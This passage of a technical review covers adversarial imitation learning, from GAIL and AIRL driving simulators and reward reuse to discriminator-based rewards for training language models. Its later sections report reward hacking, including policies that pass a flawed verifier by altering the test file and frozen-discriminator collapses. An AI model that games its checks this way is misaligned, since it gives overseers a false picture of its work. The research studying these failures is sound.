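Konstantinidis and colleagues at CARIAD, a German automotive software company, trained a shared policy for vehicles and pedestrians in the company's own simulator. They adjusted the reward to discourage early endings and added random noise to the recorded human actions before passing them to the discriminator. Without this noise, which has the same spread as the policy's, the discriminator could distinguish the learner from the humans by the randomness of its actions, however well it drove. But the noise also keeps the discriminator from penalizing that amount of jitter, so this step would not by itself fix unsteady steering.

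Much of the work by Konstantinidis and colleagues concerns speed. Many models describe the map again from each car's point of view at every step. Their model gives each piece of road its own coordinate system, so it processes each piece only once per simulation. On two driving datasets, the model was faster, more accurate in position and more robust than several conventional designs.

Training many cars together remains unstable, and *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason. Suppose a learned car drives well while two of its neighbours, controlled by the same policy, collide. Recordings rarely contain such a scene, so the discriminator gives the good driver a low D. If D falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the reward −log(1 − D) falls from 0.69 to 0.05. The discriminator correctly classifies the scene as unlike the recordings, but the lower reward penalizes a car that could not have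 prevented the collision.

The problem grows with traffic. A car with 10 neighbours takes part in 10 pairings, but there are 45 pairings among the neighbours themselves. Guo and colleagues therefore split the discriminator. One part sees the car and the map and outputs a score S. Another sees the car and one neighbour *j* at a time and outputs I_j. The reward is

$$r=-\log(1-S)-\sum_j w_j\log(1-I_j)$$

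where the weight w_j shrinks with distance. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it doesn't improve its own driving at their expense. Guo and colleagues start from a cloned policy and keep a cloning loss during training, as Bronstein and colleagues recommend. Training was more stable than with a single discriminator, and the method achieved state-of-the-art realism on the 2025 edition of Sim Agents, a traffic simulation benchmark based on Waymo's driving data.

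Splitting the discriminator into parts limits the rewards it can represent. A driver who brakes because the second car ahead is braking responds to a relation among three cars, but no part of the discriminator takes all three as input. The policy may learn some of this behaviour from the cloning loss, but the guarantee from matching visits does not cover rewards that depend on such relations.

Adversarial training now has competitors, including reinforcement learning without human data. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe a model trained this way by driving among copies of itself for more than 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It achieved state-of-the-art results on three driving benchmarks. They add that such training needs a carefully tuned reward to produce realistic behaviour.

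*RLFTSim* (2026) keeps the human data but drops the discriminator. It starts from an imitation model and improves it by reinforcement learning, with the realism score of Waymo's simulation challenge as the reward. Using a fixed score avoids the changing reward that makes adversarial training oscillate. But a policy can learn to exploit whatever the score doesn't measure, and a high score is weaker evidence of realism once the policy has been trained to maximize it. A discriminator has the advantage of being retrained as the policy changes, so it can detect new differences from the human data.

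Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, found a GAIL-style model about as accurate as behavioral cloning on recordings from German intersections. But they trained the model offline and largely with the cloning loss, so the comparison doesn't test how well the surrogate reward guides a policy that learns by practice.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) values adversarial methods because they learn "interpretable reward functions capturing human driving preferences". This is much closer to the identity claim than to anything Kuefler and colleagues asserted. A policy can produce realistic trips under a reward that has little to do with preferences, so such trips are not evidence for the identity claim. Konstantinidis and colleagues use AIRL's reward formula,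 but they train the policy alongside the discriminator, so their results do not test whether the learned reward would be useful outside that joint training.

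## Whether the learned reward can be reused in a changed environment

A driver model trained on Californian highways may later have to control a car with weaker brakes or drive on a road with a different layout, and its old policy may then choose the wrong actions. The learned reward could be more useful than the policy, because a new agent could train with it in the changed environment and find actions that work there. This works only if the reward captures what the expert was trying to achieve, not just what the expert did on the original road.

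GAIL's surrogate reward cannot be reused in a changed environment. Once GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator D outputs 0.5 everywhere, so a new agent trained on the surrogate has no reason to prefer one action over another. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

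In practice, training stops before D is exactly flat, but the remaining differences in D reflect how the expert differs from the last learner. If the last learner on the three-lane road had overused the centre lane, a new agent trained on its discriminator would avoid that lane, even though the expert prefers it. Fu and colleagues note that rewards from the end of training are generally hard for a new agent to learn from, because they fit the latest policy and no longer correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Their own method reduces the problem by also training the discriminator on the learner's data from the previous 20 rounds.

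### Reward shaping

A reward that does express preferences can still mislead a new agent. Let Φ(s) be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Reward shaping adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. Over a long trip, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, and the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) restate in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*: any other term added to the reward will change the best policy for some reward and some environment. Demonstrations by an optimal expert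 therefore can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action *a* leads to A and action *b* leads to B. A and B both lead back to S. There is no discounting, and the potentials of S, A and B are 0, 1 and −1.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action *a* in S | 0 | 1 |
| Action *b* in S | 0 | −1 |
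| Return from A | 1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to go to A and back forever. If the environment changes so that *a* leads to B and *b* leads to A, an agent trained on the true reward switches to *b*. But an agent trained on the shaped reward keeps choosing *a*, which still earns 1, so it visits B every time.

The shaped reward in the table misleads the agent because it depends only on the state and the action, so its values still reflect the old destinations. If the program computed the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches, with the same potentials, action *a* would now earn −1 and the agent would choose *b*. Similarly, a driving reward that favoured a certain steering angle in a bend would fail in a car with different steering, but one that favoured a position in the lane would not fail in this way.

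### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

The program already has π(a|s), the learner's probability of the action, and inserts it into the formula, so training D only requires learning *f*. The log-odds of this D are *f* − log π(a|s). Using them as the reward trains the policy to maximise *f* plus an entropy bonus.

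When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but *f* still differs between actions. It equals log π_E(a|s), the log of the expert's action probability. If the three-lane driver can choose any lane at each step, *f* is −0.22 for the centre lane and −2.30 for each side lane. The difference of 2.08, or log 8, is the fixed extra reward for the centre lane that, together with an entropy bonus, reproduces the expert's split of 10, 80 and 10 per cent.

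This *f* still only records the expert's actions. For an expert that maximises reward plus entropy, log π_E equals the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the overall value of the state. The advantage depends on where each action leads in the training environment, so a new agent trained on it elsewhere would tend to copy the old actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into two networks:

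$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here *g* is the reward to be reused and *h* is a shaping term. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a single outcome, the advantage has the same form:

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where V*(s) is the best achievable total from state *s* onwards, including entropy. Training can then match *g* to the true reward and *h* to V*. In the three-state example, *g* cannot take on the misleading shaped values, because they differ between the two actions in S and *g* has only one value there. After training, the engineer discards *h* and trains a new agent on *g*.

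### The conditions behind the theorem

Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, all states are linked, and training reaches the optimal *f*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The three-state example shows why links matter. A and B are linked through S, but no state leads to both S and A. With γ = 0.9, an alternative reward of 0.9 in S, 0 in A and −2 in B fits the expert's behavior as well as the true reward of 0, 1 and −1. Starting from S, moving back and forth between S and A earns a discounted total of 4.7 under either reward. Suppose a new environment also lets the agent wait in S. Waiting there forever earns nothing under the true reward but 0.9 per step under the alternative, for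 a discounted total of 9, so an agent trained on the alternative would never visit A. If waiting had been possible during the demonstrations, the expert's choice not to wait would have ruled out the alternative reward.

Another theorem in the paper covers any method that recovers a state-only reward. Its stated conditions don't include determinism, but its proof needs it because one step assumes that each action has a single outcome. For example, in an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all the states are linked, but every policy is equally good, so behaviour gives no evidence about the reward.

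Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward that gives the right policy in every environment must depend on the state alone. This is too strong as written, because adding a shaping term computed from the state the agent actually reaches makes the reward depend on the next state but leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The proof's example uses a reward that depends on the action, and the claim does hold for such rewards.

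For driving, the most doubtful condition is that the true reward depends only on the state. A driver who dislikes hard braking has a reward that depends on the action, and *g* cannot represent it unless the state includes the braking. The unknown constant can also create survival or termination bias when episodes vary in length.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities. The reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when *g* depended only on the state, but learned a shaped version of it when *g* could also depend on the action.

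The theorem does not strictly cover these problems if outcomes are random, but counting equations suggests why AIRL succeeded. A hidden shaping potential leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged only if its expected next value is the same for all four actions in a state. That gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for the potential's 16 unknown values. In a random problem, only a constant potential is likely to satisfy them all.

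Two further tests changed the environment between learning the reward and using it. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, passing a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right during the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and the test disabled and shrank its two front legs. The table gives true scores in the changed environments, averaged over five runs.

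| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, an agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The other methods led the agent along its old path, which the wall now blocked. The disabled ant scored only 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward, but it learned to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant runs sideways.

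The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, because they differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. The GAIL row shows how the old policy performs without further training, so it doesn't test GAIL's reward. Making *g* a linear function of the state in these tasks may also have helped AIRL, by limiting how much of the original route *g* could encode.

When the environment stayed the same, GAIL and AIRL performed about equally. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a state-action reward scored higher on a pendulum and HalfCheetah, and GAIL scored higher on Ant and a swimming robot. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. Restricting the reward to states made it reusable in a changed environment, but in the original environment it lowered AIRL's score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892.

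### Training a new agent from scratch

Gleave and colleagues repeated the maze experiment and also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, since two rewards can differ at every step and still have the same best policies. Their measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state *s* when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let m̄ be the average of m over randomly drawn states. The adjusted reward is

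$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\big(m(s') - \bar m\big)$$

If shaping lowers the reward for leaving a state, it lowers m for that state by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions (steps from one state to the next), and the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The distances in the table use transitions from a policy that acts at random, and the scores are true returns averaged over nine runs.

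| Reward | Distance | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons of trips | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed, even in the original maze. The state-action reward had a correlation of about −0.2 with the true reward, yet the policy trained alongside it scored −5.1. These results are strong evidence for Kuefler and colleagues' point that a surrogate can lead a policy to good behaviour while differing greatly from the true reward, and equally strong evidence against reusing such a surrogate. Gleave and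 colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions that AIRL's own policy took, and a new policy takes other transitions while it learns.

EPIC may overstate AIRL's distance from the true reward. It pairs states at random, including pairs that no single step could connect, and a learned reward is not trained on such transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this produces inaccurate reward values. The scores of the new policies do not have this problem. New policies trained on the true reward and on the reward learned from comparisons scored well, so AIRL's low scores are less likely to come from reinforcement learning failing to optimise a good reward.

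A small distance can also be misleading. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's kind is sound, which roughly means that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns in a given environment. For example, adding the same huge term to a reward and to its exact opposite makes the two sums almost perfectly correlated. If that term depends on the next state but averages to zero for every action, it does not change which policies are best, so the best policies for the two sums are still opposite. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss, but it is very loose. For 16 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, with uniform coverage of all transitions, the bound can be as large as about 164,000 times the product of the distance and the size of the reward.

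The maze results conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward worked almost perfectly after the wall moved. The implementation of AIRL seems to matter a great deal. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) also had trouble with AIRL in *f-IRL*, where their implementation scored at most 19 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated robots, even after heavy tuning. When they trained a new HalfCheetah policy on the reward it had learned, the return was about zero.

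The f-IRL method keeps the reward separate from the discriminator. In each round it trains the policy on the current reward, uses a discriminator to estimate which states the expert visits more often than the learner, and adjusts a state-only reward network accordingly. Unlike in GAIL, the discriminator's output is used only to correct the reward, which remains after the learner matches the expert and the corrections stop. Policies trained from scratch on this reward reached 82 to 102 per cent of the expert's return on the four robots.

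On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141, compared with 130 for AIRL and 316 for the true reward. The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues scored 146 in the same comparison. Reuse therefore doesn't depend on adversarial training, and all three methods recovered less than half of the true reward's score. (The paper's figure for the transferred GAIL policy, −29.9, is actually Fu and colleagues' maze score.)

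A lasting reward can still depend on the environment. In a test by Ni and colleagues, an agent had to visit every part of a square room equally often, starting from one corner. The learned reward increased with distance from that corner, presumably because distant places are harder to reach. If the agent started in the opposite corner, the same reward would probably keep it there.

### Whether the learning algorithm is to blame

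Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's framework is sound and that its poor results come from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. They replace the condition about linked states with one about the matrix P, which contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy:

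$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal S| - 1$$

where I is the identity matrix and |𝒮| is the number of states. In terms of behaviour, this means that the expert eventually ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. Using random matrix theory, they show that a large random P almost always meets this condition.

The argument uses random matrices that allow a jump from almost any state to any other, with at most a few obstacles, whereas a car or a point in a maze can only move to nearby states. The proof is also incomplete. It shows that no hidden shaping remains if the learned reward already equals the true one, but it should start from a learned reward that might differ. An environment that ignores the agent's actions is a counterexample, because it can satisfy the rank condition even though behaviour there reveals nothing about the reward.

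Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, both for learning the reward and for training the new agent. They tested three changes to the maze and two to the ant's legs. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best in all five cases and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, which they attribute to the extra variance from learning on data from older policies. This finding could also explain why Ni and colleagues failed with AIRL, since their version used SAC.

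### What demonstrations can identify

Better training cannot recover information that the demonstrations lack. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited demonstrations. Which ones remain depends on how the expert chooses actions.

An expert's behaviour is most informative when its probability of taking an action falls exponentially as the action gets worse. How often it takes each action then shows how much worse that action is. If the reward can depend on the next state, two ambiguities remain: shaping, and any change that keeps the average reward of each action the same. Suppose an action leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and −10 fit the expert's behaviour as well as 0 and 0, because both average to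 zero. If the good outcome becomes certain in a new environment, the action is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When an action's outcome probabilities have changed, a reward can fit the original behaviour perfectly and still give that action any value, so no guarantee about the new environment is possible. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which is another reason to restrict the reward, as AIRL does. But this restriction is an assumption about the expert that may be impossible to confirm from the demonstrations.

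An expert that always acts optimally reveals less about the reward. In states the expert never visits, the reward can take almost any value that doesn't make entering those states worthwhile. Recordings of careful drivers are therefore consistent with a reward that makes a crash slightly worse than ordinary driving and with one that makes it a million times worse. Both rewards would produce the same driving on a dry, empty road, but they could lead to very different choices on ice, where every option carries some risk.

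Skalse and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations from several environments, which narrows the set of rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour. In the three-state example, a single demonstration after the actions were swapped would rule out the shaped reward, because the expert would choose *b* while the shaped reward favours *a*.

### Goals outside the training environment

This bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers often judge a system by its behaviour in training, but the same behaviour can fit several goals. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. The agent does what the user wants as long as A is available, but if A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's least preferred outcome, over B.

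The environment can also change in subtler ways. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards in a small grid that have the same best path when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cliff with a penalty of 4. Watching the agent where it cannot slip would not reveal which reward it had learned.

They also built a reward that equals the true maze reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on a random policy's. Yet new policies trained on it scored about −30, as badly as those trained on AIRL's state-action reward. The distance was large, at 0.40, only when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which often got past the wall and then wandered.

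A policy trained with GAIL is even harder to check because it comes with no usable reward to examine. As the maze shows, tests in altered environments can rule out a wrong goal only if it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal in at least one test.

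## Training language models on example answers alone

Reinforcement learning works best on language models when a program can check the answer. This program, called a verifier, compares a mathematical result with the known one or runs a piece of code, and turns the outcome into a reward. No verifier exists for a literature review, a poem or a research proposal, though good examples of all three are easy to find. Kuefler and colleagues had much the same problem with their highway recordings, and since late 2025 several groups have tried their solution on language models, using a discriminator to supply the reward.

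Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe the simplest version, which they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes reasoning and then an answer. The discriminator, a second language model, receives the prompt and the answer without the reasoning, and outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is simply D, the probability of A. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, the program skips most of the discriminator's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold.

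### How text fits the framework

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment simply appends that token. The reward comes at the end, so the whole answer can count as a single action taken in response to the prompt. The data set fixes how often each prompt *x* occurs, whatever the policy does. Matching occupancy measures therefore means matching the probability of each answer *y* given its prompt:

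$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z,y\mid x),\qquad D^*(x,y)=\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{p_E(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here *z* is the reasoning. If two policies give each answer to a prompt with the same probability, they earn the same return under any reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer, even if they reason differently. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that there are far too many possible chains of reasoning to compute the sum. A model that reasons first therefore can't simply maximise the probability of the reference answer, but it can be trained with reinforcement learning, which needs only samples.

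Some questions have exactly one right answer. If the reference set always gives that answer and the policy gives it with probability *q*, the best D is 1/(1 + *q*) for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Bou and colleagues train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. After this rescaling, it makes no difference whether a right answer earned 0.5 or 1, so on these questions an ideal discriminator would train the policy just as a verifier does. In practice, the result depends on how close a real network comes to this ideal.

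### Tasks with a hidden verifier

Bou and colleagues chose three tasks that a program can check. They used the program to score the policy but not to reward it. In the first task, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it edits a small Python file so that three or four given numbers combine into a target. In the third, it works out a molecule's formula from SMILES notation, which describes the molecule's structure as a string of symbols.

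The table gives scores in per cent and model sizes in billions of weights. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers is the language-model version of behavioural cloning.

| Task | Policy size | Fine-tuning | Verifier as reward | Discriminator of the same size as the policy | Larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6 | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (size 4) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (size 32) |
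| Molecular formulas | 8 | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (size 32) |

With a large enough discriminator, the learned reward worked about as well as the verifier on the first two tasks. The leads of one and two points are within the margins of error. Those margins are about the size one would expect from testing on 800 questions, so they don't appear to cover differences between training runs. The policies with a learned reward also trained for longer. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out questions, and someone without a verifier could not have identified that checkpoint.

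Fine-tuning failed at multiplication, presumably because the product alone doesn't show how to calculate it. On molecular formulas, fine-tuning beat every form of reinforcement learning, so a learned reward was unnecessary there.

The learned reward's 14-point lead over the verifier on formulas is harder to interpret. Bou and colleagues suggest that a verifier gives no signal when all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, whereas the discriminator can still rank them. At a success rate of 10 per cent, all eight would be wrong 43 per cent of the time. But another of their runs, which multiplied D by the verifier's verdict, scored 77.6. Wrong answers still received zero reward in that run, and all the right answers to a question are the same formula, so the reward should have been nearly equivalent to the verifier alone. The ten-point difference between that run and the verifier-only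 run suggests that luck in training has a large effect on scores in this task.

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the discriminator's score correlated negatively with the true error, and more strongly so for larger discriminators. Bou and colleagues plot the correlation over the course of training and do not quote a single value. A negative correlation is only weak evidence that the score tracked the size of the error, because right answers have zero error and should score highest anyway. On Countdown-Code, the average error also fell more steadily with the discriminator as the reward than with the verifier, which is better evidence. Near misses probably received higher rewards than wild guesses.

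The discriminator had slightly more information than the phrase "reference samples alone" suggests. Its prompt for Countdown-Code includes the rules for a valid solution, and its prompt for multiplication describes the reference answers as exact products. Bou and colleagues also ran a program to remove invalid solutions from the Countdown-Code references. The discriminator started as a pretrained model that could already do some arithmetic, so it did not have to infer the rules from examples.

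### Why another group found much less

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on their version of Countdown-Code, where using D as the only reward barely improved the policy's accuracy. On a second task, repairing faulty Python programs, it did not improve accuracy at all, although the policy learned to make small edits, as human programmers do. They infer that the examples show the style of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly.

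Training time and discriminator size probably explain much of the conflict. Damani and colleagues used a discriminator the same size as the policy and trained for about 117 steps, one pass through 15,000 prompts in batches of 128. In the other study, the largest discriminator overtook the verifier only by step 4,000, after the equivalent of 17 passes through 15,000 prompts, and the smaller ones levelled off or got worse.

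The text the discriminator receives also matters. A bare number has almost no style, so the discriminator for multiplication had few shortcuts, while longer texts offer many.

### Style as a shortcut

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the discriminator the written reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts AIRL to language models and needs examples of expert reasoning. They label the policy's text positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's and negative if it doesn't. They also add errors to expert texts and label the results negative, so that both classes contain writing in the expert's style and in the policy's. They argue that labeling text only by whether the expert or the policy wrote it rewards style.

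An experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supports them. Without the answer comparison, the reward correlated more strongly with formatting (0.28) than with correctness (0.18). Comparing answers raised the correlation with correctness to 0.47. Adding the corrupted texts raised it to 0.54 and cut the correlation with formatting to 0.11. The 3-billion-weight policy solved 31 per cent of the problems without the answer comparison and 56 per cent with it.

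However, comparing a final answer with the expert's is close to what a verifier does on problems like these. R-AIRL is therefore better evidence about what plain labels fail to teach than about how well models learn without a verifier.

R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and data set. On GSM8K the gains were 14 to 16 points. On medical questions and a broad set of exam questions they were at most 2.5 points, close to the margin of error, and in two cases fine-tuning was better. A verifier did better than R-AIRL in all nine. R-AIRL usually worked best with one score at the end of the text. One model reached only 38 per cent on GSM8K when every token was scored, compared with 86 per cent with a single score. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, so a rising reward does not prove that the model is improving.

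Length is another easy cue for a discriminator. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories, a discriminator reading the full stories relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down during training. Training became steadier when another model first condensed each story into a description of its plot, style and tone, and the discriminator received only the description. However, someone then has to decide which properties are worth imitating, which is part of the judgement that a learned reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

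### Combining the discriminator with a verifier

Damani and colleagues' main method multiplies D by the verifier's output, so an answer has to be both right and human-looking to get much reward. On the faulty programs, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, about as high as with the verifier alone. But the policy trained with the verifier alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, while the one trained with the product kept its edits about as small as human ones.

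A verifier can be a poor substitute for the true reward. In their version of Countdown-Code, the policy could also pass by altering the file that tests its solution. When policies were fine-tuned and then trained on this flawed verifier, the rate of cheating stayed above 96 per cent. With the product as the reward, the rate was 1 per cent, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

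An ideal discriminator would not have kept cheating that low, because it discourages cheating only when the policy cheats more often than the examples do, and one in ten of the example solutions cheated. If the policy cheats in about 1 per cent of its answers, the best D for a cheating answer is close to 0.9, so the surrogate should encourage more cheating until the policy cheats as often as the examples.

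### Comparing answers in pairs

Instead of classifying single answers, a discriminator can compare two answers to the same prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use this for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". Their discriminator gives each answer a score S, and training minimises

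$$-\log\sigma\big(S(x,y_{\text{teacher}})-S(x,y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score is

$$S^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

This is the log density ratio again, plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the average reward of the group.

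The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o scored answers to a test set of user requests, with 50 meaning equal to a reference answer. An adversarially trained student with 14 billion weights scored 52.1, the teacher 51.7, and a fine-tuned student 50.6. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher, so it had copied the teacher's phrasing more closely, but its answers scored lower.

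Equal scores do not mean that the student's answers had become indistinguishable from the teacher's. When Ma and colleagues ran the same method on a smaller student, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer 89 per cent of the time, averaged over training. Scores also depend on which model evaluates the answers. One gave that student an average of 48.7, and another gave the same answers 42.6. The surrogate reward improved the student but left it far from the match that the theory describes.

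Ma and colleagues then filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps, so that the discriminator could still detect faults the student had shown earlier. Average scores rose by one to two points. However, including the student's older answers also shifts the target slightly. Suppose the teacher gives one type of answer 80 per cent of the time, and the student has just reached the same rate, but only 50 per cent of its stored answers are of that type. The discriminator then compares the teacher with a mixture that contains 65 per cent of that type, so its score still favours that type and pushes the student past the teacher's rate. Keeping only about 16 steps of history limits this error.

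In RARO, a method by Cai and colleagues, one model acts as both policy and critic. The critic is given an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and a fixed amount for a tie. If that amount is 0.55, a tie has the higher expected reward whenever the critic is less than 55 per cent sure which answer is the expert's. The policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller amount for a tie. Without ties, a policy as good as the expert would receive 0 or 1 at random.

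On puzzles that combine four numbers to make 24, RARO scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 57.7 for training with a verifier and 40.7 for fine-tuning. It fell further behind the verifier on DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems, where the largest model scored 57.5 per cent with RARO and 66.2 with a verifier. A likely reason is that a solution to the number puzzle is easy to check, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, and the critic is no better at mathematics than the policy.

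The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent when the critic classified single answers instead of comparing them, and to 35.9 when it did not reason first. Bou and colleagues matched a verifier's results with a discriminator that does neither, so comparison and reasoning can't be essential everywhere. Their tasks were easier, and their best discriminators were larger than the policy. They also used the probability D as the reward, whereas the single-answer critic outputs a sampled 0 or 1, which is much noisier.

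### Frozen and retrained discriminators

All these methods keep retraining the discriminator, which takes a lot of compute when it is a large language model. Ye and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator, which takes less. They trained it on the answers of a fine-tuned student, then used it as the reward without updating it further. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The student had overshot, as a policy on the three-lane road does when the reward stays fixed. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps. But Ye and colleagues required an acceptable answer length when choosing which checkpoint to report, so length may not have been fully under control even with a discriminator that kept learning.

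Bou and colleagues saw a more striking collapse when they trained a policy to write research abstracts. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the policy's prompt asked only for a plausible abstract, without naming a field. The discriminator, a frozen commercial model (Claude Haiku 4.5), had to pick the real abstract from a pair, and its prompt named the field. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. No two were worded alike, and the topic was not biomedical by the study's definition.

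Retraining the discriminator stops it from rewarding this kind of collapse. If one in a thousand reference abstracts were about oysters and microplastics, but 98 per cent of the policy's abstracts were, the optimal D for that topic would be about 0.001. When a discriminator with 14 billion weights trained alongside the policy, almost all the policy's abstracts became biomedical. The variety of topics dipped at first, then returned to roughly its starting level.

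The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because Haiku was not trained on the reference abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a probability. The experiment by Ye and colleagues isolates it better.

### Choosing among several answers

After training, the discriminator can still pick the best of several answers. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which the discriminator compared the policy's answers two at a time. With 16 answers per problem, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent.

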